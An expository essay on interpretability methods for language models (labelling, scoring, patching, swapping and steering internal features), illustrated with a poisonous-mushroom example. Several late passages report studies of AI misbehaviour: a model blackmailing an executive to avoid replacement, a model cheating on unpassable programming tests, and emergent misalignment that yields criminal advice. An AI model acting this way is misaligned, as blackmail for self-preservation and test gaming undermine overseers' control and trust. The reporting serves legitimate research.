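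New inputs can also help to decide how broad a content description should be. Researchers could fit a map for "poisonous" using only mushrooms, then copy activations from prompts about foxglove, antifreeze and frayed cables into the cook's question about chanterelles. If the foxglove and antifreeze activations produce warnings and the cable activations don't, "poisonous" is a better description than "poisonous mushroom" or "dangerous". If none of them produces a warning, the map may capture something specific to mushrooms, or it may fit the examples without identifying a variable. Testing it on mushrooms and wording that weren't used in the search would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

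## Evidence from labels and correlations

An alignment map starts from an already proposed description, such as "poisonous". For most features, researchers find a component first and then look for a description that fits it. A sparse autoencoder often has tens of thousands of components, too many for people to read through, so language models now write most of the labels and test them.

### How a component gets its name

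Most current methods adapt a procedure that Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2023. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe it and its cheaper successors. In outline, the researchers:

1. run the model over a large body of text and record how active the component is on each token;
2. show a second language model the passages where the component was most active, and ask what they have in common;
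3. give only the resulting label to a model that predicts how active the component will be on each token of some text;
4. compare the predictions with the recorded activations.

If $a_t$ is the component's activation on token $t$ and $s_t$ is the prediction, the score is the correlation between the two:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}$$

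Here $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are the averages. The score is 1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and close to 0 when the two are unrelated.

Predicting every token takes a lot of compute, so many researchers now use classification tests. In "detection", a language model reads the label and picks out the passages in which the component was active. In "fuzzing", some tokens in each passage are marked, and the language model judges whether the marked tokens activate the component. Researchers often report the result as an AUROC, the probability that the language model ranks a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

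*Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a simple version of the test on a network built so that few of its neurons are active at once. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled 100 randomly chosen neurons based on the passages that activated each one most strongly. For each neuron, it then sorted 20 new passages into those on which the neuron was active and those on which it was silent, with ten of each. Its average accuracy was 0.866, 43 per cent higher than for a conventional network that predicts text equally well, which puts the conventional network at about 0.61, not far above guessing. One neuron in the sparse network responds to planning verbs such as "brainstorm", and another to the moral at the end of a story.

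### What a perfect score would establish

Suppose the label "poisonous" gets a perfect score for component 4,117. This is good evidence for claim 2, that the component tracks poisonousness, at least in text like the test passages. But the label "something that writers warn against" might score just as well. To distinguish between them, a researcher needs passages where only one label applies, such as passages about an edible species with a bad reputation, and a random sample of text will contain very few of these.

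The score is not evidence for claim 3, that changing the component changes the answer. A duplicate of the component with the same incoming weights, but with every outgoing weight set to zero, would be active on exactly the same tokens and earn the same label and perfect score, but changing it could not alter the output. Training may be unlikely to produce unused components, so one that tracks something complex probably has some use in the network. But claim 4 depends on knowing what that use is, which the score doesn't show.

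### False alarms and misses

The passages that activate a component most strongly are a poor test of whether its label fits. They leave out weaker activations, where the component may respond to other things, and all the passages that fit the label but don't activate the component.

A label can score highly even when its neuron responds to clearly different kinds of text. *DUNE* (2026), which describes a method for dividing neurons into more specific subunits, reports on three neurons in a Gemma model. One responded to web styling and conversational prose, and its label scored 0.64. Another responded to chemistry, biology and software, and its label scored 0.79. The third responded to mathematical notation and everyday prose, and its label scored 0.93.

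Tests with equal numbers of active and silent passages also conceal misses. Suppose that a judge who knows only the label "poisonous" is right about 95 per cent of the passages that activate component 4,117 and 95 per cent of those that don't. Its accuracy on a balanced test is 95 per cent. In ordinary text, however, the component might be active in only one passage in 1,000. The probability that it is active in a passage that the judge thinks fits the label is then

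$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 0.019.$$

So the component would be silent on about 98 per cent of the passages that seem to fit its name.

In 2023, Jing Huang, Geiger and colleagues applied a stricter standard to labels from the OpenAI project. They checked whether each neuron was active on all the text its label described and on no other text, and found high error rates even among the labels that had scored best. Autoencoder features have similar faults. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of a feature thought to mean "God" that might be active on any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God.

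Some misses come from the way autoencoders are trained. David Chanin and colleagues showed in 2024 that a feature for words beginning with S can fail to activate on particular words, such as "short", because a narrower feature for that word activates instead. They called this absorption, and the sparsity penalty encourages it. Suppose that the activations for "short" are the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for the initial letter and one for the rest of what the network encodes about the word. Two components, each with the value 1, reconstruct the sum with a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single component that points along the diagonal reconstructs it with the value $\sqrt{2}$, which reduces the penalty to about $1.41\lambda$.

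Component 4,117 could therefore fail to activate on text about death caps if the autoencoder has given death caps a component of their own. The passages that activate component 4,117 most strongly would not reveal this gap, since they would all be about other poisons. An engineer who attached an alarm to the component would get no warning about death caps, which are among the deadliest mushrooms.

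### Good scores in networks that have learned nothing

If labels describe what a network has learned, they should fit badly when it has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the trained models and on three randomised versions. The first version used the initial weights from before training. The second replaced all the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. The third did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model assigns to each token as it reads and writes. As a control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of tokens, so no word had a consistent input.

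Each autoencoder had 64 times as many components as the activations had dimensions, and could use 32 components at a time. For each autoencoder, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 labelled 100 randomly chosen components and took the fuzzing test. In the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers also found that scores separated trained networks from random ones. The test therefore seems to get worse at telling trained models from randomised ones as models grow.

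Heap and colleagues also measured how specific each component was to particular tokens. Let $p_v$ be the share of the component's total activation, across its top passages, that falls on token $v$. The entropy of these shares is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v.$$

A component that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models. It tended to be lower in the randomised models, where features did not become more complex with depth and many components apparently just detected a word.

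A label for such a component can be correct because random weights still pass on information about which word came in. The autoencoder recovers that information, so the label "the word *mushroom*" predicts the activations on new text. Claim 2 is true, but only because of the input, and it would be wrong to conclude from the high score that the model had learned a concept of mushrooms. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with those from randomised models and measuring more directly how abstract a feature is. For component 4,117, a high score would mean more if the test descriptions avoided "poisonous", "toxic" and the names of well-known species.

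### Features that depend on the size of the autoencoder

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Patrick Leask and colleagues argued that even a very large autoencoder would not find the network's own units, so its labels would not form the complete list of representations that researchers sometimes hope for. They compared autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 components, trained on the small language model GPT-2. When they moved components from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one, some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller one had missed something. Others could only replace components that the smaller one already had, and described the same information in finer pieces.

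Leask and colleagues then tested whether the finer components could be broken down further. They trained a second autoencoder, with 2,304 components, to reconstruct the component directions of one with 49,152. A component for "Einstein" split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". So small autoencoders leave things out, while large ones contain combinations of simpler parts. Leask and colleagues advise researchers either to look for the basic units by other methods or to choose an autoencoder size that suits the task.

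In a larger autoencoder, component 4,117 might split into separate components for deadly fungi, household chemicals and venomous snakes. Each label could be accurate, but the model would no longer appear to have a single state for poison.

### One main job per neuron

Neurons avoid this problem because they are part of the network, so researchers don't have to choose how many to look for. They largely gave up on neurons because so many seemed polysemantic. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence, including some he had helped to publish. He now thinks the neuron for cats and cars, the usual example of polysemanticity, responds to a pointed, V-shaped contour that cat faces share with the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the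 Researcher*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction.

For language models, Cammarata gives figures from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A pole, as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, defines it, is one sign of a neuron's activation. Neurons in models of this type multiply two quantities:

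$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the list of incoming activations, $g$ and $u$ are the neuron's two lists of input weights, and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The neuron adds $a\,w$ to the model's activations, where $w$ is a fixed list of output weights. The two poles can have different roles because the neuron adds a multiple of $w$ when $a$ is positive and subtracts one when $a$ is negative. Counting poles instead of neurons makes the results look tidier, since a neuron with an unrelated role for each sign counts as two poles with one role each.

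Cammarata warns against relying on the exact percentages because they depend on how weak an activation the auditor includes and what the auditor treats as one thing. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds, more weakly, to MAGA hats and people connected with him. A *Titanic* neuron seemed to have unrelated functions, but it was often predicting the word "boat". The auditing tool missed this because it examined only the preceding text.

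Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, told both critics and supporters that the work was interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. IBTimes UK reports his objections that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata's own examples show why the definition matters. The label "V shape" covers cats and cars and also predicts foxes and flames, which nobody would have guessed from "cats and cars". But he also describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy" as well, and later "do it yourself". This history explains why one neuron detects all three, but someone who knew only about "iy" would not have predicted "do it yourself". If related offshoots count as part of one meaning, more neurons qualify as having a single meaning, but their labels are less useful for predicting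 what they detect.

The OpenAI project of 2023, which Cammarata started, found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The blogger thezvi, who thinks the essay important, points out that this figure is not directly comparable with the new audit's 90 per cent. The early project studied GPT-2 XL, a much older model, and required a label to predict activations well, whereas the new audit tests whether a pole has one main job. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata re-examined 500 random neurons in GPT-2 XL with current tools and judged that about 70 per cent had one main meaning. That suggests the tools have improved a lot, though the standard had changed too.

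*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion paper, goes part of the way towards a stricter test. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model. A judge given only a neuron's description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This comparison is easy, because the judge might only have to tell passages about poisonous mushrooms from football reports and recipes. More impressively, the agents could use the descriptions to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

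They concentrate on strong activations because, in their experiments, the model performed almost as well without most of the weak ones. inneratom-ai repeated this part of the work on 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Even if each of those neurons had an accurate label, a researcher would still have to work out what thousands of them did together. In the Hindustan Times, Nanda similarly argues that a neuron that recognises pointed objects could mean something quite different in combination with another neuron.

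### Naming a feature for its causes or its effects

The *Titanic* neuron could be labeled by the stories that activate it or by the word "boat" that it predicts. Most automated labels use the first method. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, prefer to start from what a neuron adds to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but in both cases it promotes the word "John". Its automated label, written from the text that activates it, does not mention John.

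To a first approximation, one can read off what a neuron promotes from its output weights. If $U$ is the matrix that turns the final activations into a score for each word, the neuron's direct contribution to the scores is

$$\Delta = a\,U w.$$

The words with the largest entries in $\Delta$ suggest a name. (The neuron for "John" acts through negative activations, so the relevant list is $-w$.) Shone and Dunlap examined output weights with a more refined tool and found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases. Neurons in early layers are harder to interpret this way, because later layers may transform what they add before it reaches the output. Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron's contribution keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which partly addresses this problem.

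A neuron can be named for its outputs or its inputs, but either kind of name has drawbacks in an explanation. If someone asks why the model wrote "John", answering that its "John" neuron was active mostly repeats the question, because the neuron was named for promoting that word. Bernache Maldonado's objection to theories that fix content by effects applies here too. A name based on inputs is independent of the output, but it may be a list of unrelated topics, and it leaves out what the rest of the network does with the information.

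A description that connected what activates the neuron to what the neuron does would be more useful. Perhaps the neuron represents that the name needed at this point is John. If so, it should also be active when the text asks for the first name of the singer of "Imagine", even though that text mentions neither hackers nor apostles. Tigges and colleagues work toward such descriptions by tracing which other neurons drive a neuron and which ones use its output. They group the neuron's activations by the function they serve more than by the similarity of the texts.

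The choice also depends on what people want the feature for. Steering a model with a labelled feature relies on what the feature does to the output, while reading the truth of a statement off the activations relies on what the feature responds to. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by both criteria and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons' names evidently carry some information about what activates them, but a researcher with a set of examples can often get more from the activations by ignoring the names.

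### Workings that may have no names

Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argued in a 2024 personal essay that even if researchers agreed on the right units and how to name them, the names might leave out much of how a model works. He accepted that networks represent many features of their input as directions, but disputed the stronger assumption that the whole computation consists of such features, each of which a person could understand in isolation.

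A program that repeats a step ten times may keep a counter. The counter is essential to the program, but it corresponds to nothing in the input or the output, and the inputs on which it had the value 7 would have nothing visible in common. Language models might contain variables like this. They would score low on any method that relies on the passages that activate a variable most strongly, and researchers might discard them as uninterpretable.

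Smith also doubted that a feature has one meaning everywhere. He had studied how small Pythia models match verbs to nouns across a relative clause, and several autoencoder features seemed to indicate whether the noun was singular or plural. The passages that activated these features most across the whole dataset suggested something more specific. But within that circuit the features functioned as markers of number, so he did not conclude that the narrower description was correct. If a feature's meaning depends on its use, a label written without reference to any circuit can be misleading even when it predicts activations well.

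His most far-reaching argument comes from Dennett, who denied that a system must contain an explicit statement of everything it knows. A chess program can obey the rule for moving knights without any state that represents the rule, because the knowledge may lie in the way many processes work together. In that case, a complete catalogue of features would not include the rule. Naming a feature can also postpone an explanation. For example, saying that a network recognises Arabic with its Arabic feature does not explain whether the feature responds to the alphabet or to the grammar.

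None of this shows that current models work in ways nobody can name, and Smith did not claim that it did. The Goodfire results count somewhat against the more pessimistic versions of his view, since a large majority of neurons seem to have functions that people can describe. They do not resolve the knight example, because someone can describe every neuron in a chess program correctly and still not find the rule in any of them.

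In "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976), Drew McDermott criticized programmers who named a main loop "UNDERSTAND" and then credited the program with understanding. He suggested calling the loop "G0034" to see whether the programmer could still persuade anyone that it understood something. Feature labels have more evidence behind them than McDermott's examples, because researchers choose them after recording what the component does and can test them on new text. But these tests measure only how well a label predicts the component's activity. "Poisonous" may accurately predict when component 4,117 is active, and a reader will also take it to mean that the model knows something about poison.

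*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) uses neuron descriptions to sort the activity it measured. Many of the descriptions concern ethics, but the study does not treat them as evidence that any neuron performs moral reasoning. They come from a system called Transluce, which generates several candidate labels for each neuron and keeps the one that best predicts its activations. The system also groups neurons that are active together and gives each group a title, but the titles are not tested against activations.

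## Evidence from changing single states

Labelling a state does not settle claim 3, so researchers also change the states they have labelled. A few of these experiments bear on claim 4 as well.

### Four ways to change an activation

Let $h$ be the activations at one layer for one token, and let $v$ be a direction of length 1 labeled "poisonous". The dot product $v \cdot h$ is the amount of that direction in the activations. In each of the following interventions, researchers replace $h$ with altered activations, and the later layers compute from those.

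Ablation removes a state by subtracting the component of $h$ along its direction $v$, which leaves $h - (v \cdot h)\,v$. Patching copies a state from another run. If $h'$ is the list the model computed at the same point while reading about a death cap, researchers can replace all of $h$ with $h'$, or copy only the component along the "poisonous" direction, which gives $h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$. An interchange intervention is a patch whose result researchers predict with an algorithm.

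Steering adds a chosen amount of the direction:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the direction and a negative one weakens it. Steering doesn't require a second run, but a large $\alpha$ can produce activations that the model would never compute by itself. Researchers measure $\alpha$ in different units, so strengths from different studies are not comparable.

Swapping exchanges the amounts of two directions, $v_s$ and $v_t$. Let $V$ be the matrix with these directions as its columns. Its pseudoinverse $V^{\dagger}$ recovers the two amounts $c$ from $h$, and $\sigma(c)$ is the same two amounts in reverse order:

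$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad h \leftarrow h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

If $h$ contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 unit of "ant", then after the swap it contains 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant". The swap doesn't change the part of $h$ perpendicular to both directions.

### What a changed output leaves open

Suppose that ablating the "poisonous" direction removes the mushroom model's warning. By the standard Joshi and colleagues set out, a researcher may then claim that a change at this point changes the model's warnings under the conditions tested, but not that this is the mechanism for warnings or that the change will work on new kinds of prompt. Joshi and colleagues follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in separating three questions: whether two things go together, whether changing one changes the other, and whether a change would have made a difference in a particular case. Claim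 4 is about one particular answer, so it falls under the third question, which an average effect over many prompts does not settle. Researchers can at least rerun the same prompt with the change in place.

A second limit is that an intervention disturbs more than its target. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Briefly silencing one region of a finch's brain disrupts its song at once, because the sudden change upsets other circuits downstream. Finches can sing without that region, since those with permanent damage to it sing badly at first but then recover. Language models also compensate for ablated components, by an amount that varies from input to input. The measured effect therefore combines what the component was doing with how the rest of the network reacted.

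In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed that a patch can succeed with a direction that the model does not use. Suppose that two of the numbers in $h$ are $x$ and $y$. The number $x$ is 1 for poisonous species and 0 for others, but no later layer reads it. The number $y$ is always 0 in ordinary use, but later layers would turn any increase in it into a warning. The model produces its ordinary warnings without using either number. A researcher patches along the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, from a death cap with $(x,y) = (1,0)$ to a chanterelle with $(0,0)$. The death cap's component along the diagonal is $1/\sqrt{2}$ and the chanterelle's is 0, so the patch adds $(0.5,\ 0.5)$ to the chanterelle's activations. Because $y$ is now 0.5, the model warns about the chanterelle. The diagonal satisfies claims 2 and 3, because it tracks poison through $x$ and changes the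 answer through $y$, even though it plays no part in any ordinary warning.

Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion and reported cases in real language models. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, including Geiger and Icard, replied in 2024 that the definition was too broad, because explanations everyone would want to keep can also count as illusions. They blamed the reported cases on how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their patches. Neither side disputes the arithmetic. The risk is greatest when researchers search for whichever direction produces the effect they want, since that search may well find $y$.

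### Telling content from a lever

Hu and colleagues advise researchers to say what operation they think a component performs, and then to predict which later quantities should change and which should stay the same. For a content description, these predictions can be quite specific. Let $f_i(c)$ be the correct answer to question $i$ about the thing $c$. If a state represents $c$, and researchers make it represent $c'$ instead, then the answer to each question should become

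$$f_1(c'),\ f_2(c'),\ f_3(c'),\ \dots$$

Alternatively, the state may be a lever that pushes the output in one direction whatever the question, as a switch for prohibitions would in the mushroom model. A lever for "Beijing" would make the model say "Beijing" whether someone asks for China's capital or its main language. A state that represents China should lead to "Beijing" for the first question and "Chinese" for the second, and should not affect answers to questions that have nothing to do with countries.

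### From spider to ant

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran tests of this kind on several of Anthropic's Claude models. They first needed a direction for each concept. At each layer $\ell$, they measured how a small change in the activations for one token alters the final activations for that token and all later ones. They averaged the results over a thousand texts:

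$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Each row of $U J_\ell$, where $U$ again turns final activations into word scores, is a direction for one token. On average over many contexts, adding some of the "spider" direction makes the model more likely to write "spider" now or later.

This construction makes some of the results unsurprising. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had picked a sport and was about to name it, swapping "Soccer" with "Rugby" in its internal state made it name rugby. A state that only made the model more likely to output the word "Rugby" would have had the same effect.

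The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" provides a better test because the word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The "spider" direction was still strong in the middle layers, and when Gurnee and colleagues swapped it with the "ant" direction, the model's first choice changed from 8 to 6. If the "ant" direction had only made the model more likely to output the word "ant", the model would have answered "ant". Another prompt asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small". Swapping the directions for the English words "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long".

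Gurnee and colleagues repeated the experiment on 50 prompts with a hidden intermediate step, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The model's first choice changed to the answer that fit the replacement in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The "ant" direction might already contain some of the answer, 6. A test for this compared swaps of the intermediate concepts with direct swaps of the answers at different depths in the network. The concept swaps took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 per cent, so the model seems to have used the concept of the animal before working out the number of legs.

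As another control, the researchers built a second direction for each hidden concept without measuring its effect on what the model said. They averaged the activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. Word directions typically accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance in the result, but swapping that part alone produced the replacement concept's answer on 61 per cent of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28 per cent, and on only 6 per cent when the researchers held the relevant word directions fixed. Labelling the whole averaged direction "spider" might therefore have been right about its content, but most of that direction had little effect on the answer except through the word directions.

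### One swap and several questions

In the experiment most relevant to content, Gurnee and colleagues kept the swap the same and varied the question. When they swapped in "China" for "France", the model answered the three questions about France with China's capital, language and continent. They then tried countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions per category and 12 swaps per question. The answer that suited the replacement ranked first in 76 of the 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101.

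A 40 per cent success rate is far from a reliable generalisation. Still, a lever could not have produced the result for China, since the three correct answers have little in common except China. The totals count single trials, so one swap may have worked for a country's capital and failed for its language, whereas the content description predicts that it will work for both. Swaps failed mostly where the original concept's direction had been weak beforehand. They worked best for countries and badly for number words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers in another way, or that its states for numbers may not line up with the directions for number words.

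These results rule out the idea that the "China" direction only makes the model say a particular word. But the direction could represent either the country or a pattern in how people use the word "China", since both would lead to "Beijing". The same uncertainty applied to the "Texas" features.

Some outputs stayed the same after a swap. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped its internal state for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while it read the question that followed. It then said the passage was in French. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still tell when someone had inserted a French sentence. The results were similar for all eight passages.

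Before the swap, the "Spanish" direction was active about equally often in all these tasks. Claims 1 and 2 were therefore true for every task, but claim 3 was true only for naming the language and the author, not for continuing the text. There is also no good answer to which language the model represented after the swap. Saying that it represented the passage as French explains why it named Hugo, but not why it wrote the next sentence in Spanish. A description of what this model represents has to include which of its processes use the state.

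Ablation gave a similar division. The researchers removed the ten strongest word directions for each token, except those for words the model was about to write. When they did this across a wide band of layers, accuracy on the prompts with a hidden step fell almost to zero, but the model still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

### Emotion concepts

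Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found their directions without measuring what they made the model do, which lowers the risk of picking out a mere lever. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion $e$, the researchers averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions:

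$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \bar{h}$$

The researchers then removed the directions that varied most in emotionally neutral text. The resulting vectors responded to more than emotional vocabulary. In prompts that differed only in how many milligrams of Tylenol a user had taken, the vectors' activity changed as the dose rose from safe to dangerous.

In the first steering experiment, the model chose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time against a given rival would be chosen about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" steering and 15 per cent with "hostile".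 Across 35 emotions, the size of the steering effect correlated strongly with how well the vector's activity had predicted preferences before any steering (r = 0.85).

In a second experiment, the model played Alex, an email assistant that learns that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the finished model recognised the scenario as a test too often to attempt blackmail. They measured the strength $\alpha$ as a fraction of the typical length of the activations, and the table gives results for $\alpha = 0.05$.

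| Steering | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

The third experiment used seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. As the strength of "desperate" increased from −0.1 to 0.1, the share of runs in which the model cheated rose from about 5 to about 70 per cent.

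The "desperate" vector therefore changed behaviour in two unrelated settings, each time as one would expect of desperation. A vector that controlled only blackmail would not affect programming. One that controlled only emotional language doesn't fit the results either, because steering towards "desperate" made the model cheat more without any visible sign of desperation in what it wrote. The vector could still control misconduct more generally, but the results for other emotions count somewhat against this. Steering slightly towards anger increased blackmail. Steering strongly towards anger reduced it, because the model told the whole company about the affair and so gave up its threat. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the effect does not depend simply on whether an emotion is pleasant.

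These predictions are much looser than the one about the ant's six legs, because several outcomes would fit "angry". If strong anger had led to even more blackmail, that would have seemed natural too. Sofroniew and colleagues describe some of the effects as unexpected, and emotional explanations are easy to think of afterwards. The evidence would be stronger if people who had seen only the emotion words had predicted, before any steering, how each vector would change each behaviour.

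Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the vectors track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text. They do not persistently track the emotions of any one character, including the assistant, although the model can retrieve this information from earlier tokens. So the claim that the model resorted to blackmail because it represented itself as desperate goes beyond the evidence. A safer claim is that the model represented desperation as relevant to what came next.

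### Persona features

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on computer code with security flaws, and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used steering to study why a narrow fault in training can spread this way, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They got the same effect by training on bad advice about health, law and other subjects. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, for example, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

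They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million components to compare the model before and after this training. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 components whose activity had increased the most, and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers without making more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" component. Adding it made GPT-4o answer in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them less misaligned. The increase in its activity separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones without error. Its activity had already increased when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored zero on the test for misalignment.

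Wang and colleagues chose the ten components because they could cause misaligned answers, so this effect is not independent evidence about what the components represent. The differences between the components are more informative. Steering with "toxic persona" made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, while steering with a component for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. A component for sarcasm in fiction was more active in models trained on obviously wrong advice, and those models gave more absurd answers. These results are evidence against the idea that a single switch makes a model bad.

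But they fall well short of the pattern for China. Almost any nasty answer fits the label "toxic", and the label gives no reason to expect the facts to stay correct. No trained model's mixture of misbehaviour matched that of any one component, and Wang and colleagues think that an explanation may require work on circuits. The component could also represent a style of speech rather than a kind of character. Researchers could try to test this with passages about a courteous murderer and a kind nurse who repeats a patient's abuse. The component should be more active on the murderer if it represents toxic characters, and more active on the nurse if it represents toxic speech.

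*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes steering in both directions in three open models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. It keeps the rule of choosing the steering strength that produces the most misaligned answers while at most 10 per cent of answers are incoherent. A strength chosen this way shows the most a component can do when steered, which may be much more than it does in ordinary use.

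### When steering goes wrong

In May 2024, Anthropic reported that it could steer Claude 3 Sonnet with features from a sparse autoencoder. The model normally advised "Walk" for getting to the grocery store down the street. When Anthropic set a feature for transit infrastructure to five times its usual maximum, the model advised walking across the bridge. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce such results with Llama 3.1 8B and publicly available autoencoders.

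Their first attempts worked. The unsteered model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, and steering with a coffee feature changed this to coffee. Other features did not behave as their labels suggested:

- On "My favorite sport is", the unsteered model wrote "baseball". A tennis feature changed this to soccer at strength 1 and to tennis only at strength 2.
- A feature for the effects of coffee on health produced coffee at strength 5 and hot tea at strengths 6 and 8. At 8, the grammar also began to suffer.
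- A feature for "pigeons and airborne topics" turned a hummingbird into an American robin, and increasing the strength from 2 to 10 did not produce a pigeon.

Ronge and colleagues present these cases as examples, not a representative sample, so the cases don't show how often steering fails. They also sampled the continuations with some randomness and a fixed seed. A small disturbance of any kind might therefore have changed "baseball" to "soccer", which makes one continuation weak evidence about a feature. Their general warning is still justified. Steering worked best in the middle layers, tended to produce chaotic output in early ones and had little effect in late ones, and the useful strength varied by feature. A researcher who can adjust the layer, the strength and the prompt has many chances to find a demonstration that supports the label.

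The feature in their title, labelled "references to coffee", shows a better use for steering. It was also active on "coffin", and when the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead. The meaning had hardly changed, so the feature probably represents the letters "coff" and not coffee. The intervention could correct the label because the researchers chose a prompt where the model could avoid those letters and still say nearly the same thing.

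AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published in 2025, compared steering with simpler ways of getting a concept into a model's output. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than every method that altered the activations, and further training of the model came second. Features from sparse autoencoders were not competitive, either for steering or for detecting concepts in text. These results are important for controlling models but tell us less about what internal states represent. A prompt can change thousands of states at once, so its success doesn't show what any one of them represents. A state could also represent poison accurately even if adding more of it was a poor way to make the model write about poison. The benchmark does, however, undermine the practice of treating a few striking demonstrations as confirmation of feature labels in general.

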